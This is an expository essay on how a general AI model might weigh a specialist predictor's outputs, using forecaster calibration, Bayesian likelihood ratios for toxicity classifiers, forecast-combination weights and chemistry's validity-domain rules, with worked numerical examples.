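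### A forecaster over 120 days

Suppose a forecaster has given one of four probabilities of rain on each of 120 days, and you expect future days to be like these.

| Forecast | Days | Days with rain | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 25% | 70 | 21 | 30% |
| 0% | 14 | 0 | 0% |

It rained on 48 of the 120 days, so your probability of rain before hearing the forecast is 40%. If you hear only that she is at least 75% confident, the day is one of the 36 in the top two rows, and it rained on 27 of those, or exactly 75%. If you hear only that she is at most 25% confident, the day is one of the other 84, and it rained on 21 of those, or exactly 25%. The condition also holds at every other threshold. Because rain is a yes/no question, total trust about rain requires nothing more. But reflection fails, because you should believe 70% when she says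 75%, and 30% when she says 25%.

To see what the difference is worth, suppose you can buy a ticket each day that pays $1 if it rains, and you buy whenever the probability you are using is higher than the price. The table shows the profit over the 120 days at two prices, and the total squared error of the probabilities.

| Probability used | Squared error | Profit at 72 cents | Profit at 28 cents |
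|---|---|---|---|
| Your 40% every day | 28.80 | $0.00 | $14.40 |
| Her forecast | 21.25 | $1.08 | $16.92 |
| Her forecast, corrected by the record | 21.00 | $1.68 | $18.32 |

Her forecasts beat your prior on all three measures, and the corrected forecasts beat hers. For example, if you took her forecasts at face value, you would buy at 72 cents on all 36 days when she says 75% or 100%. Using the corrected forecasts, you would buy only on the 6 days when she says 100%, because her 75% is corrected to 70%, and a 70% chance isn't worth 72 cents.

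You can therefore trust a forecaster who is more accurate than you and still improve on her forecasts. You can do this without knowing any meteorology, because her record shows that her forecasts of 75% and 25% are a little too extreme. The track-record argument for preemption depends on the premise that a less accurate person can't exceed the authority's accuracy, but here you can.

A specialist can be much worse calibrated than this and still deserve trust. For example, a classifier might output only 60% or 40% but always favor the correct answer. A general model that starts at 50% would never make worse decisions by using those outputs as its own probabilities, and would often make better ones, so it should trust them. But if it also knows the classifier's perfect record, it should be certain of the answer rather than 60% confident.

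Her advice would lose money if her record were slightly worse. If it had rained on 18 of the days when she said 75%, instead of 21, her total squared error would be 22.75, still much lower than the 28.13 from forecasting the new overall rate of 37.5% every day. But of the 36 days when she was at least 75% confident, it would have rained on only 24, or 67%. Someone who bought tickets at 72 cents on her advice would lose $1.92, while someone who ignored her would buy none. A specialist can therefore beat the general model comfortably on a benchmark's average score and still be the worse one to follow for some decisions.

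### More information or better judgment

How you should use an expert's probability also depends on why the expert is better than you. Hall's *Two mistakes about credence and chance* distinguishes a database-expert, who has more information than you do, from an analyst-expert, who is better at judging what a given piece of information supports. Hall's subject is objective chance, such as a radioactive atom's probability of decaying within the hour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness*, he regards chance as an analyst-expert, so you shouldn't automatically adopt the chance of an outcome, but the chance given the information you have is a better guide than any alternative.

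You can adopt a database-expert's probability as it stands if the expert knows everything you know and more. An analyst-expert may lack some of your evidence, so you should ask what the expert would conclude with that evidence added. If *e* is what you know and the expert doesn't, the rule becomes:

Pr(*q* | the expert's probability for *q* given *e* is *t*) = *t*.

A weather model is an expert of both kinds, since it has far more data about the atmosphere than a language model and uses it better. A toxicity classifier that reads one comment is at most an analyst, because the general model has both the comment and the thread around it. The general model should therefore try to determine what the classifier would output given the thread. Sometimes it can do this by adding the thread to the classifier's input, but if the classifier can't handle the longer input, the general model has to guess.

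Bokros, whose model Lange cites in support of total evidence views, thinks laypeople very rarely both have evidence the expert lacks and can judge it as well as the expert would. Suppose an amateur detective finds a clue that the police lack, and it seems to point to suspect B. The chief inspector, who has seen the whole file, suspects A, and might see that the clue fits the case against A even better. The amateur should hand over the clue and then defer, and may do best to defer even before the inspector replies. A general model should be in a position to judge new evidence more often than a layperson, because predictors leave out so much that is easy to interpret. For example, it doesn't take expertise on toxicity to see that a commenter was quoting someone else.

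### Deferring as far as one is confident

Bokros judges rules of deference only by how accurate they can be expected to make your beliefs. By that standard, you should adopt an expert's probability outright if you are certain that the expert is more accurate than you and has all your evidence. But you are almost never certain of this, so Bokros proposes an average:

new probability = *w* × the expert's probability + (1 − *w*) × your prior,

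where *w* is your probability that the expert really is the more accurate of you. If the general model is 90% sure of this about the classifier, it should move from 30% to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%. Preemption is the special case in which *w* is 1. When *w* is 0.99 the result is 79.5%, which hardly differs from deferring.

The weight also has to depend on what the expert says. Bokros suggests that you stop believing the expert knows better when it seems more likely that you misjudged the expert than that the claim is true. You might be 99% sure that your doctor knows better than you on any medical question, but 99.9999% sure that nobody should take 4,000 pills an hour. If your doctor tells you to take that many, you should stop trusting the doctor on this question.

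Averaging is a clear improvement on a switch, but an average can't fall outside the two numbers being averaged. If you and the expert have separate evidence for the same conclusion, you may be justified in being more confident than either of you was alone. Bokros accepts that averaging fails when you have evidence that the expert lacks. Averaging also fits the 120 days badly, because no single weight gives the right answer for both forecasts. Moving from 40% to 70% when the forecaster says 75% takes a weight of about 0.86 on her forecast, but moving from 40% to 30% when she says 25% takes about 0.67.

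### What real reasoners can manage

Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, objects that the usual theories of deference are too demanding for real people. If a weather app gives a 30% chance that a hurricane will hit London on Thursday, an ideal Bayesian responds using a prior for the hurricane, a prior for the app displaying exactly 30%, and a view on how likely that display would be if a hurricane were coming. The ideal Bayesian also has such opinions about every other expert, claim and number. Most people have never considered a hurricane in London and have no such opinions.

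Reflection is simpler, but Roussos argues that treating it as a constraint on priors still requires you to have opinions about claims you have never thought of. It also covers only plain probabilities, but experts often report comparisons, averages or conditional probabilities. If two experts disagree, you can't adopt both their probabilities.

He therefore proposes treating the expert's report as an outside constraint, where you set your probability to the reported number and then revise whatever depends on it. If the app gives a 60% chance of rain, and you think you have a 50% chance of being late for work if it rains and a 10% chance if it doesn't, your new probability of being late is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%. The method also handles conditional reports. Eva thinks her lifetime risk of ovarian cancer is 4%. Her doctor tells her it would be about 23% if she had a certain mutation, which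 one person in a thousand has. Until she gets her test result, her overall risk should rise only slightly, to 4.02%.

The objection applies less strongly to a general model than to the policymakers Roussos has in mind. A language model can produce a probability for almost any claim, although a number it produces on demand may not reflect a settled opinion. It also doesn't need a view in advance about every possible output, because a developer can sort a predictor's past outputs into a few bands and count how often the outputs in each band were right, as with the four forecasts above. This requires a record of past outputs, so a general model that finds an unfamiliar tool with no published record is in much the same position as the person looking at the app.

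Roussos's method also has drawbacks. It would have you adopt a forecaster's 75% even if you knew that 70% was better. He admits that it can't handle experts who contradict each other, because the last report overrides the earlier ones. But his point about revising whatever depends on the report is important for a general model, which could otherwise quote a specialist's storm track correctly and then give evacuation advice based on its own earlier guess.

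He defends deferring to imperfect experts by arguing that we know they are not perfectly calibrated but don't know how they err. The argument is strong when that is true, because correcting an expert without a record can easily do harm. Over the 120 days, copying the forecaster reduces the squared error from 28.80 to 21.25, and using her record to correct her forecasts reduces it only slightly further, to 21.00. Someone who knew nothing about her record and averaged her forecast with 40% each day would have a squared error of 22.61, which is worse than copying her.

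## How Bayes' rule combines a track record with a prior

The forecaster's 120-day record was enough to correct her forecasts. A record can also show how far a general model should move from its prior when a specialist's prediction differs. The rule for working this out comes from decision theorists of the 1970s, who wanted to know how someone should act on an expert's advice without having the expert's knowledge.

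*Decision Analysis Expert Use* (Morris, 1974) presented the first theory of the problem that was fully consistent with Bayesian probability. Morris thought that consulting an expert is like running an experiment, as Valsecchi (2018) explains in *Learning from Experts*. An expert states a probability to sum up what they know, and the listener treats it as data, much like a thermometer reading.

To interpret a reading, you have to know how the instrument behaves. Morris has you imagine that an honest clairvoyant tells you the event will happen, and then asks how likely the expert would be to say what they said. You do the same on the assumption that the event won't happen. Dividing one answer by the other gives the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule then says:

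new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false.

*Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* contrasts this "supra-Bayesian" procedure with the linear opinion pool, the kind of weighted average Bokros proposes. By 1986 there were so many competing methods that Genest and Zidek needed a taxonomy of them in *Combining Probability Distributions*. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) reports that the field still has no settled theory of which method is right. The Bayesian method needs likelihoods, which are usually guesses for a human expert, but a developer can estimate them for a predictor by counting cases in its record.

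### From a flag to a probability

Suppose a general model reads a comment and gives it a 20% chance of being toxic, so its own answer would be "safe". It then calls a classifier that flags 90% of toxic comments and 15% of harmless ones, and the classifier flags this one. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.15 = 6. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, and multiplying by 6 gives odds of 1.5, or a probability of 60%.

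Counting comments gives the same answer. Of 1,000 comments like this one, 200 are toxic, and the classifier flags 180 of those. It also flags 120 of the 800 harmless ones. So 180 of the 300 flagged comments are toxic.

The general model should therefore change its answer to "toxic", but with only 60% confidence, well below the classifier's 90% hit rate. Whether 60% is enough to delete the comment depends on how bad it would be to delete a harmless one. If the general model had started at 10%, the same flag would have raised its estimate only to 40%, and it should have kept its answer. A likelihood ratio of 6 changes the answer only when the prior is above 1 in 7.

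The false-alarm rate matters more here than the hit rate. A classifier that caught every toxic comment, with the same false-alarm rate, would have a ratio of 6.7 instead of 6. Halving the false-alarm rate would double the ratio to 12 and raise the final probability to 75%. Anyone auditing a classifier to interpret its flags should therefore test it on many harmless comments.

### When the specialist gives a probability

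Many classifiers output a score between 0 and 1 instead of a flag. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, treat a stated probability as data in the same way. They use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, which are 0 for a probability of 50%, positive above it and negative below it. In their example, the expert's log-odds average +1 when the event is going to happen and −1 when it isn't, and in both cases they follow a bell curve with a variance of 1.25. Bayes' rule then becomes:

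new log-odds = prior log-odds + 1.6 × the expert's log-odds.

The 1.6 is the gap between the two averages (2) divided by the variance. This expert is too cautious, so a listener who starts at 50% should end up more confident than the expert, moving to 75% after hearing 67% and to 92% after hearing 82%. By the same formula, a listener who starts at 20% and hears 67% should end at 43%.

The expert's number may already include some of the information in the general model's prior. Morris's follow-up paper, *Combining Expert Judgments*, proves that for a numerical quantity you should multiply a calibrated expert's probabilities by your own and rescale them to add up to 1. That rule is easy to misuse with a classifier. Suppose 20% of the comments on a website are toxic, and 60% of those that the classifier scores at 0.6 are toxic. A score of 0.6 then raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.5, a likelihood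 ratio of 6. A general model whose only other information is the 20% base rate should therefore estimate 60%. If it instead multiplies its prior odds of 0.25 by the score's odds of 1.5, it counts the base rate twice and gets 27%.

*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) starts from a reference prior that everyone shares, such as the base rate, and measures how far each expert's opinion departs from it. If the decision maker has private knowledge, Kahn includes their opinion as that of one more expert.

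### How much a longer record adds

The rates of 90% and 15% must be estimated from the track record, and estimates from a small sample can be inaccurate. A standard way to allow for this is to treat every possible rate as equally likely before looking at the record (a uniform Beta prior). After *k* flags in *n* cases, the estimated rate is (*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). The table applies this formula to a flagged comment with a prior probability of 20%.

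| Toxic comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | Estimated rates | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | No record | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 9 of 10 | 3 of 20 | 0.83 and 0.18 | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| 180 of 200 | 30 of 200 | 0.90 and 0.15 | 5.8 | 0.59 |
| 10 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 0.92 and 0.05 | 20 | 0.83 |

The records in the second and third rows have the same raw percentages, and the longer one raises the probability by only six points. For a single comment, only the average estimate of each rate matters, and the averages are close. But the short record is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 5% to 36%, while the long one narrows the range to about 11% to 21%. This uncertainty matters when a general model screens thousands of comments, because a wrong rate would push all its probabilities in the same direction.

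The last row shows the danger of using raw percentages. A classifier with no false alarms on 20 harmless comments gets an infinite ratio, so a single flag would make the general model certain. With the Beta estimate, the ratio cannot exceed *n* + 2, where *n* is the number of harmless comments in the record. If the general model gives a claim a one-in-a-million chance of being true, a specialist would need a spotless record on about a million false claims to raise that chance to 50%. No doctor has a record that long, which gives a more exact reason to refuse the doctor's 4,000 pills an hour.

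A uniform prior probably undervalues a new tool, because it makes the general model ignore an untested classifier completely. If a developer knows that similar classifiers catch about 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flag about 20% of harmless ones, the developer can start as if the record already contained 10 toxic and 10 harmless comments with those results. A flag from an untested classifier would then raise the general model's probability that a comment is toxic from 20% to 50%, and adding the short record in the table would raise it to 56%.

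All these figures assume that the new comment resembles those in the record.

### Evidence counted twice

They also assume that the flag gives the general model new information. The general model has already read the comment, and if it and the classifier learned from the same labelled comments, they may be reacting to the same words. Goldman's test for a second expert applies here too, so the calculation needs the rates at which the classifier flags toxic and harmless comments among those where the general model has already given this answer.

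Suppose a developer collects old comments that the general model called safe while giving them about a 20% chance of being toxic. Among these, the classifier flagged 70% of the toxic comments and 20% of the harmless ones. Both rates are worse than the overall 90% and 15%, because toxic comments rated at only 20% tend to be subtle, and harmless comments rated that high tend to contain something that looks toxic. The ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.20 = 3.5, and a flag raises the probability that such a comment is toxic from 20% to 47%.

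Out of 1,000 such comments, the classifier still flags 300, but only 140 of them are toxic, not 180. That is less than half, so the general model should keep its answer of "safe".

Getting these numbers requires logging the general model's answer before each call to the specialist, because a published hit rate doesn't include them. The useful part of that log can be small. If the general model catches 80% of toxic comments by itself, it misses only 40 in a test set with 200 toxic comments.

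If flagged comments in the same log turned out to be toxic equally often whatever the general model answered, the model should ignore its own answer, because that answer adds no information to the flag.

Valsecchi mentions the extreme case of "the ultimate yes-man", who reflects your own opinion whether or not it is right. A general model could accidentally turn a specialist tool into a yes-man. If the tool accepts free text and the general model describes a comment as "this obviously rude message", the tool's output will partly reflect that description.

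Kahn shows how much correlation can matter with an example of two forecasters who are equally good and slightly overconfident. One gives a 70% chance and the other 80%, on a question where the reference prior is 50%. The combined probability is 88% if their forecasts are independent once you know the outcome, but only about 75% if the correlation is 0.95. Adding more forecasters doesn't solve the problem, because with a correlation of ρ between each pair, any number of equally good forecasters are worth at most 1/ρ independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, a hundred forecasters provide less evidence than two independent ones.

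### Combining two numbers

When the question is how hot it will be tomorrow, there are no hits and false alarms to count, only errors of different sizes. In 1969 Bates and Granger worked out the best way to average two such predictions. Let σg be the typical size (standard deviation) of the general model's errors, σs that of the specialist's, and ρ the correlation between them. The combined prediction is

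*w* × specialist's prediction + (1 − *w*) × general model's prediction.

If neither set of errors leans in one direction, the combined errors won't either, and their variance is

V = *w*²σs² + (1 − *w*)²σg² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσgσs.

To find the weight that makes V smallest, set its slope to zero:

2*w*σs² − 2(1 − *w*)σg² + 2(1 − 2*w*)ρσgσs = 0.

Solving for *w* gives the Bates-Granger weight on the specialist:

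*w* = (σg² − ρσgσs) ÷ (σg² + σs² − 2ρσgσs).

Suppose the general model's typical error is 1.0 degree and the specialist's is 0.5. The specialist predicts 20.0 degrees for tomorrow, and the general model predicts 21.5.

| Correlation of errors | Weight on the specialist | Combined prediction | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 20.3 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 20.2 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 20.0 | 0.50 |
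| 0.8 | 1.33 | 19.5 | 0.45 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the specialist is exactly 1, so the general model should discard its own prediction. Full replacement is therefore a special case of weighing, and the formula gives *w* = 1 exactly when ρ = σs/σg.

Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, illustrate the condition with an example in which one forecast is just the other plus unrelated noise. The noisier forecast contains no new information, so its best weight is zero. In the temperature case, the general model's error variance of 1.0 would consist of the specialist's 0.25 plus 0.75 of noise. A developer can use the condition to measure what Constantin and Grundmann claim about undercut evidence.

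Above that correlation, the general model's prediction gets a negative weight. Both predictions tend to miss on the same side, with the general model missing by more, so the best guess lies beyond the specialist's number, away from the general model's. Radchenko and colleagues warn that the weights are unstable here, because a small mistake about the correlation can change them a lot. Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero, in which case the general model should copy the specialist at every correlation from 0.5 up, rather than only at 0.5. However, Radchenko and colleagues found that zero is rarely the best cutoff, and that a better one can noticeably improve forecasts of inflation and unemployment.

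### What the weight assumes

The Bates-Granger formula assumes that the predictions are unbiased, and *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) makes the same assumption when it restates the weights. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, describes a regression that handles biased predictions by estimating a correction along with the weights.

The assumption that you know the error sizes and their correlation is harder to satisfy. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues explain in *The forecast combination puzzle* why "optimal" weights often do worse in practice than a plain average. Estimating the weights from data introduces noise, which can add more error to the combined forecast than the better weights remove. According to *Forecast combinations*, researchers who ignored correlations often got better results than those who tried to estimate them.

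That advice mostly comes from combining forecasts of similar quality, and it doesn't transfer well to a general model and a much better specialist. In the temperature example, a plain average has a typical error of 0.56 degrees even if the errors are uncorrelated, which is worse than the specialist alone. Ignoring the correlation means giving the specialist a weight of 0.8, which beats copying the specialist only if the true correlation is below about 0.31. Even with uncorrelated errors, the best weight reduces the typical error only from 0.50 to 0.45. If nobody has measured the correlation and the two models may have learned from the same data, copying the specialist looks like the safer default.

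The formula also treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad. But for someone planning an evacuation, underestimating the wind is worse than overestimating it. *Forecast combinations* reports that the best weights depend strongly on such asymmetries.

The weight doesn't depend on how far apart the two predictions are. A specialist that predicted 60 degrees for tomorrow in Oslo would still get its usual weight of 0.8. Lindley (1983), in *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions*, recommends replacing the usual bell curve with a t-distribution, which allows for occasional very large errors. With a suitable t-distribution for the specialist's errors, a prediction far out of line with everything else loses most of its influence.

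### Whether the general model has a prior

A language model's 20% may be a meaningless number that it produced only because it was asked for one, and Bayes' rule can't turn that into a sensible conclusion.

Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested whether a language model's estimates make useful priors. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and a smaller Gemini model to estimate how strongly each feature in a dataset affects an outcome, such as how a home's size affects its price, and how uncertain each estimate was. Zou and Liu then used these answers as priors in statistical models with as few as 20 rows of data, and compared the predictions with those from standard priors centred on no effect.

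The models' priors contained real knowledge. On New York home sales from May and June 2026, which were too recent for the Gemini model to have memorised, its priors cut the prediction error by 5.8%. When Zou and Liu hid the feature names, Claude returned the same uninformative default every time, so its useful answers must have depended on what the features were. In three problems built from formulas that the prompt didn't mention, Gemini got the direction of every real effect right and gave exactly zero for every irrelevant feature, but it got the sizes of the effects wrong. On 18 outside problems, its priors clearly helped on six, clearly hurt on four, and made little difference on the other eight.

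The stated uncertainty was much less useful. Intervals meant to contain 95% of the true values contained between 10% and 100% of them, depending on the dataset. Zou and Liu also cite Hobor and colleagues' audit of eleven language models, in which such intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time.

The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer, and errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded prompts and the two companies' models. If a general model answers the same question five times and gives 20% each time, the repetition is almost no evidence that 20% is right.

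These experiments concern regression effects, not the probability that a comment is toxic, and most used only the small Gemini model. Stronger models may do better. But the results suggest that a general model's prior can be right about direction, while its exact value should not be trusted much.

People's stated probabilities can also be inconsistent. Lindley and colleagues report the probabilities that one of them gave for another's eventual cause of death: 33% for heart failure, 27% for cancer, 23% for any other disease and 12% for anything else. These cover every possibility but add up to only 95%. One way to repair them is to assume that the person has a consistent underlying opinion and try to recover it from the noisy statements. Lindley and colleagues also describe an "external approach", in which an observer treats the statements as data about the world and doesn't need to recover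 the speaker's true opinion.

The objection is serious for anyone trying to recover the probability a language model actually assigns, but the external approach largely avoids it. A developer can treat the general model's "20%" as data and look up how often comments given that number turned out to be toxic. Suppose 35% did. Using the ratio of 3.5 from the comments that the general model called safe, a flag from the classifier raises the probability of toxicity to 65%, and "toxic" becomes the better answer. If only 10% did, the flag raises it to 28%. Whether the general model should defer to the classifier can therefore depend as much on the general model's track record as on the classifier's. Experiments are needed to test whether language models take either record into account.

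Zou and Liu also compared two ways of using a language model's prior when its quality is unknown. A switch either used the prior in full or dropped it, while a mixture combined it with a standard prior and gave more weight to whichever fitted the data better. Across 40 tests on outside datasets, the switch did up to 13.9% worse than the best available choice, and the mixture up to 7.5% worse. The switch did badly when it relied completely on a harmful prior. A rule that tells a general model either to defer to a specialist or not carries the same risk.

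## Membership of the validity domain as a reason to defer

A classifier's error rates depend on the comments it was tested on. Suppose it flagged 90% of toxic comments and 15% of harmless ones in a test that used only an online encyclopedia's discussion pages, and the general model now has to judge a message from a gaming chat. The classifier will return a flag in the usual format, but nobody has measured how often it flags toxic and harmless gaming messages, so the likelihood ratio of 6 may not apply. Testing it on another million encyclopedia comments would make the measured rates more precise, but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about gaming chat.

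A specialist's validity domain is the range of cases for which its track record is evidence of its accuracy. Lange's "domain mismatch" and the idea of local trust both depend on someone being able to tell which cases those are. Chemists have a lot of experience with this problem because they often have to predict the effects of untested substances.

### The rule from chemistry

A structure-activity model predicts what a chemical does, such as how toxic it is to fish, from features of its molecules. In 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which coordinates their chemical safety rules, agreed on the *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models*. The principles list five things that should accompany such a model before a regulator considers it: a defined endpoint (the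 exact property that the model predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, measures of how well the model fits and predicts, and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism.

Accuracy figures are meaningful only for chemicals inside the domain, according to the OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship [(Q)SAR] Models* (2007). Its simplest example is a line relating the narcotic effect of alcohols to their molecular weight. Suppose the measured alcohols have two, three, four, six and seven carbon atoms. Pentanol has five, so it is the same kind of molecule and its weight falls between two measured ones. Methanol has one and octanol has eight, and the guidance puts both outside the domain.

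The guidance also describes cases where even a straight-line relation failed. In one series of aldehydes, the relation between toxicity and a standard measure of solubility breaks down above ten carbon atoms, because the larger molecules act by a different mechanism. In a related series, the smallest member, acrolein, is considerably more toxic than the rest of the series would suggest.

The guidance doesn't claim that a validity domain has a sharp boundary. If developers draw the domain narrowly, the predictions inside it are more reliable, but more chemicals get no prediction. How much reliability to give up for coverage depends on what the prediction is for.

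### Measuring membership

To measure membership, a developer describes each case by a list of numbers, called features, and compares the new case's features with those of the training cases. A molecule's features might include its weight and number of rings, and a comment's might include its length and how often each word appears. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), which presents a software library for chemists, lists 11 ways to make this comparison, so the calculation is easy to run. Choosing a method is harder because different methods can give different results for the same case.

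The simplest method records the lowest and highest value of each feature in the training data and accepts any input whose features all fall within those ranges. This ignores which combinations of values occur. If the training comments were either short and full of insults or long and polite, a long comment full of insults would pass on both features, although the training data contained none. The smallest convex shape around the training cases excludes some of these empty regions but can still include others. *Determining Domain of Machine Learning Models using Kernel Density Estimates* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of training cases that lie on a circle, where the convex shape includes the whole empty middle.

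Measuring the distance to the nearest training cases accounts for holes in the training data. Chemists often use Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of substructures two molecules share divided by the number found in either, and runs from 0 to 1. *ToxLens* (2026) sorted test molecules into four groups by their highest similarity to any training molecule. The predictor's average AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a random toxic molecule above a random harmless one, was 0.77 in the least similar group and 0.86 in the most similar. Its stated probabilities were also less well calibrated on unfamiliar molecules, with an average error of 0.13 instead of 0.08. The effect of similarity differed between tests. For one test of binding to the oestrogen receptor, the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.96 with similarity, while for a standard test of mutations it varied only modestly. *ToxLens* therefore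 warns against treating similarity as a rule about individual molecules.

Distance also depends on which features the developer chose. Word overlap puts "you are not an idiot" very close to "you are an idiot". Similarly, the OECD notes that two chemicals with a similarity of 0.8 on one list of fragments may not be similar on another. *Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory* (2026) compared how well distance identified low-error predictions under several ways of describing molecules. Its own description worked best in five of seven tasks, but the benefit was modest.

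Leverage measures how far a case is from the centre of the training data, allowing for how widely the data are spread. With one feature *x* and *n* training cases, it is

h = 1/*n* + (*x* − mean)² ÷ (sum of the training cases' squared distances from the mean).

A common warning level for leverage is 3*p*/*n*, where *p* is the number of features plus one and *n* is the number of training chemicals. For example, a model of toxicity to minnows used one feature and 86 training chemicals, so its warning level was 6 ÷ 86, or 0.07. Two of the eight chemicals in a separate test set were above it. Leverage is quick to calculate, but using it means assuming that predictions are reliable near the centre of the training data. If the training data form two clumps, the centre may lie in the gap between them. A chemical with low leverage may also contain a toxic group of atoms that none of the training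 chemicals had.

Schultz and colleagues instead estimate how densely the training cases fill each region. Their method, kernel density estimation, places a small bump over every training case and adds the bumps together. The dissimilarity of a new case is then

*d* = 1 − (density at the new case ÷ highest density at any training case).

A case in the most crowded region has a *d* of 0. The bumps have limited width, so a case that none of them reaches has a *d* of 1. This measure handles clusters, gaps and irregular shapes in the training data without special treatment, and it gives a case near one isolated training example a higher *d* than a case near fifty.

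Schultz and colleagues tested the method on four sets of materials data, such as the strength of steels, and one artificial set. They trained four kinds of model on each, which made 20 combinations, and produced unfamiliar cases by leaving whole clusters out of the training data. A case counted as outside the domain if the model's error was at least as large as the typical error from guessing the average. They scored the method by F1, which combines the share of accepted cases that were inside the domain with the share of inside cases that were accepted, and equals 1 when both are perfect. On single predictions, F1 was above 0.7 in 18 of the 20 combinations. When they sorted predictions into about ten groups by *d* and judged each group's average error, F1 was 1 in 16 of the 20.

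The scores for single predictions are less impressive than they look. In seven of the 20 combinations, the best cutoff accepted practically every case. One of those has an F1 of 0.85, but 74% of its cases were inside the domain, so accepting every case would also have scored 0.85. The dissimilarity still carried some information in all 20 combinations. The near-perfect results for groups show that it predicts average error well, which is what a general model needs to estimate a hit rate, but not that it can identify which particular predictions are wrong.

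Schultz and colleagues also warn that density estimates may fail when there are many features. Their models used at most 25 features, but a text classifier may use hundreds to describe each comment, so their results may not apply to it.

All these methods need the training data or a summary of it, which a vendor may not share. A user can measure disagreement within an ensemble without either. A developer trains many versions of a model on different samples of the data and uses the spread of their answers as a measure of uncertainty. But the versions learn from overlapping data, so they can be wrong together. A random forest, for instance, averages many decision trees, and each tree can only output averages of values in its training data. Far beyond that data, the trees may all level off at about the same number, which makes the prediction look more certain than it is. Schultz and colleagues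 found that error bars based on such spreads generally became less accurate as *d* rose, which is when users most need them.

Other measures of a model's own confidence have the same weakness. *When Should You Trust Your Predictions?* describes a model of daily passengers at a Chicago train station, built on data from 2001 to 2016. Its typical error rose from about 870 passengers in the last two weeks of that period to about 17,200 in the first two weeks of June 2020, during the pandemic. On June 1 it predicted about 20,000 passengers, and there were 2. Yet its 95% prediction intervals were about as wide in June 2020 as in 2016. A separate check on the inputs caught the problem, because the ridership figures used in the forecasts were farther from the centre of the training data than over 99% of past days.

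In *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025), a model gave 18,992 computer-generated molecules a probability above 99% of having an odor. Almost a third of them were outside the model's validity domain. A general model that assumes a molecule is inside the specialist's domain because the predicted probability is this high would often be wrong.

### A question the specialist was never built to answer

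Reactive compounds may be unsafe to inhale, so the developers of the odor model screened them out separately. Of the reactive compounds they found, 81.1% were inside the model's domain. The domain check had worked correctly, since these molecules resembled the training molecules. The model's predictions that they smell may well have been right, but it had no information about safety.

No distance measure can detect that a model predicts a different quantity from the one the user needs, because the distance depends only on the input. The OECD principles address this separately by requiring a defined endpoint as well as a domain. The endpoint has to be specific. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) gives the example of two half-lives for a chemical in the environment, one for primary degradation, which ends when the original substance is gone, and one for ultimate degradation, which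 ends when its breakdown products are gone too. A model trained on primary degradation half-lives may predict them very well and still be no use to a regulator who needs the half-life for ultimate degradation.

The same error can occur with a toxicity classifier. Its training labels may record whether raters found a comment rude enough to make them leave a conversation, while a moderator wants to know whether the comment breaks a rule against threats. A polite threat could correctly get a low score for rudeness and still break that rule. The raters' instructions, like a laboratory protocol, define what was measured more precisely than the name "toxic" does.

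A general model should be good at this check, because it only requires comparing two descriptions. The model can do this before it calls the specialist. But it needs an accurate description of what the specialist predicts, and many tools come with only a name and a sentence.

Even when the input looks familiar and the question is the right one, the correct answer may have changed since the specialist was trained, and neither check will catch this. If an ordinary emoji becomes an insult, new comments that contain it will look just like old ones, and the classifier will go on treating them as harmless. A general model with more recent knowledge may notice the change, and that knowledge is a good reason to give the classifier's old track record less weight.

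### Weaker than before, but compared with what?

A specialist can be much less accurate outside its domain. *BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 kinds of model on ten molecular properties. For each property, the researchers held back roughly the tenth of the molecules with the rarest values, which were mostly very high or very low, and trained the models on the rest. The best model, a neural network called GotenNet that uses molecules' three-dimensional structure, had an average error three times as large on the held-back molecules as on ordinary ones. Its error grew by about a quarter for vibrational energy and almost sevenfold for the dipole moment, which measures how unevenly a molecule's charge is spread.

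Many models correctly grouped the extreme molecules together but predicted values no more extreme than those in the training data. An out-of-domain prediction of "very high" may therefore be worth keeping even if the predicted number is too low.

A predictor's good record inside its validity domain may not hold outside it. In an additional test, two models predicted how readily compounds dissolve in fat compared with water. Inside the training range, a random forest had a typical error of 0.55, and a language-style model called Regression Transformer had 1.14. Outside the range, the random forest's error rose to 1.58, while Regression Transformer's was 1.16. Anyone who chose between them by their ordinary track records would have picked the worse model for unusual compounds.

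A case outside the specialist's domain may be just as hard for the general model, so being outside the domain isn't enough reason for the general model to fall back on its own judgment. Antoniuk and colleagues also gave the molecules to Llama 3.1 8B, a small general language model from Meta, without training it for the task. The table shows typical errors inside the training range and then outside it.

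| Property | GotenNet | Random forest | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.007, then 0.036 | 0.025, then 0.182 | 0.145, then 0.174 |
| Dipole moment | 0.32, then 2.17 | 0.67, then 2.90 | 1.47, then 5.64 |
| Heat of formation | 5.4, then 15.5 | 24.4, then 139.9 | 93.4, then 263.0 |
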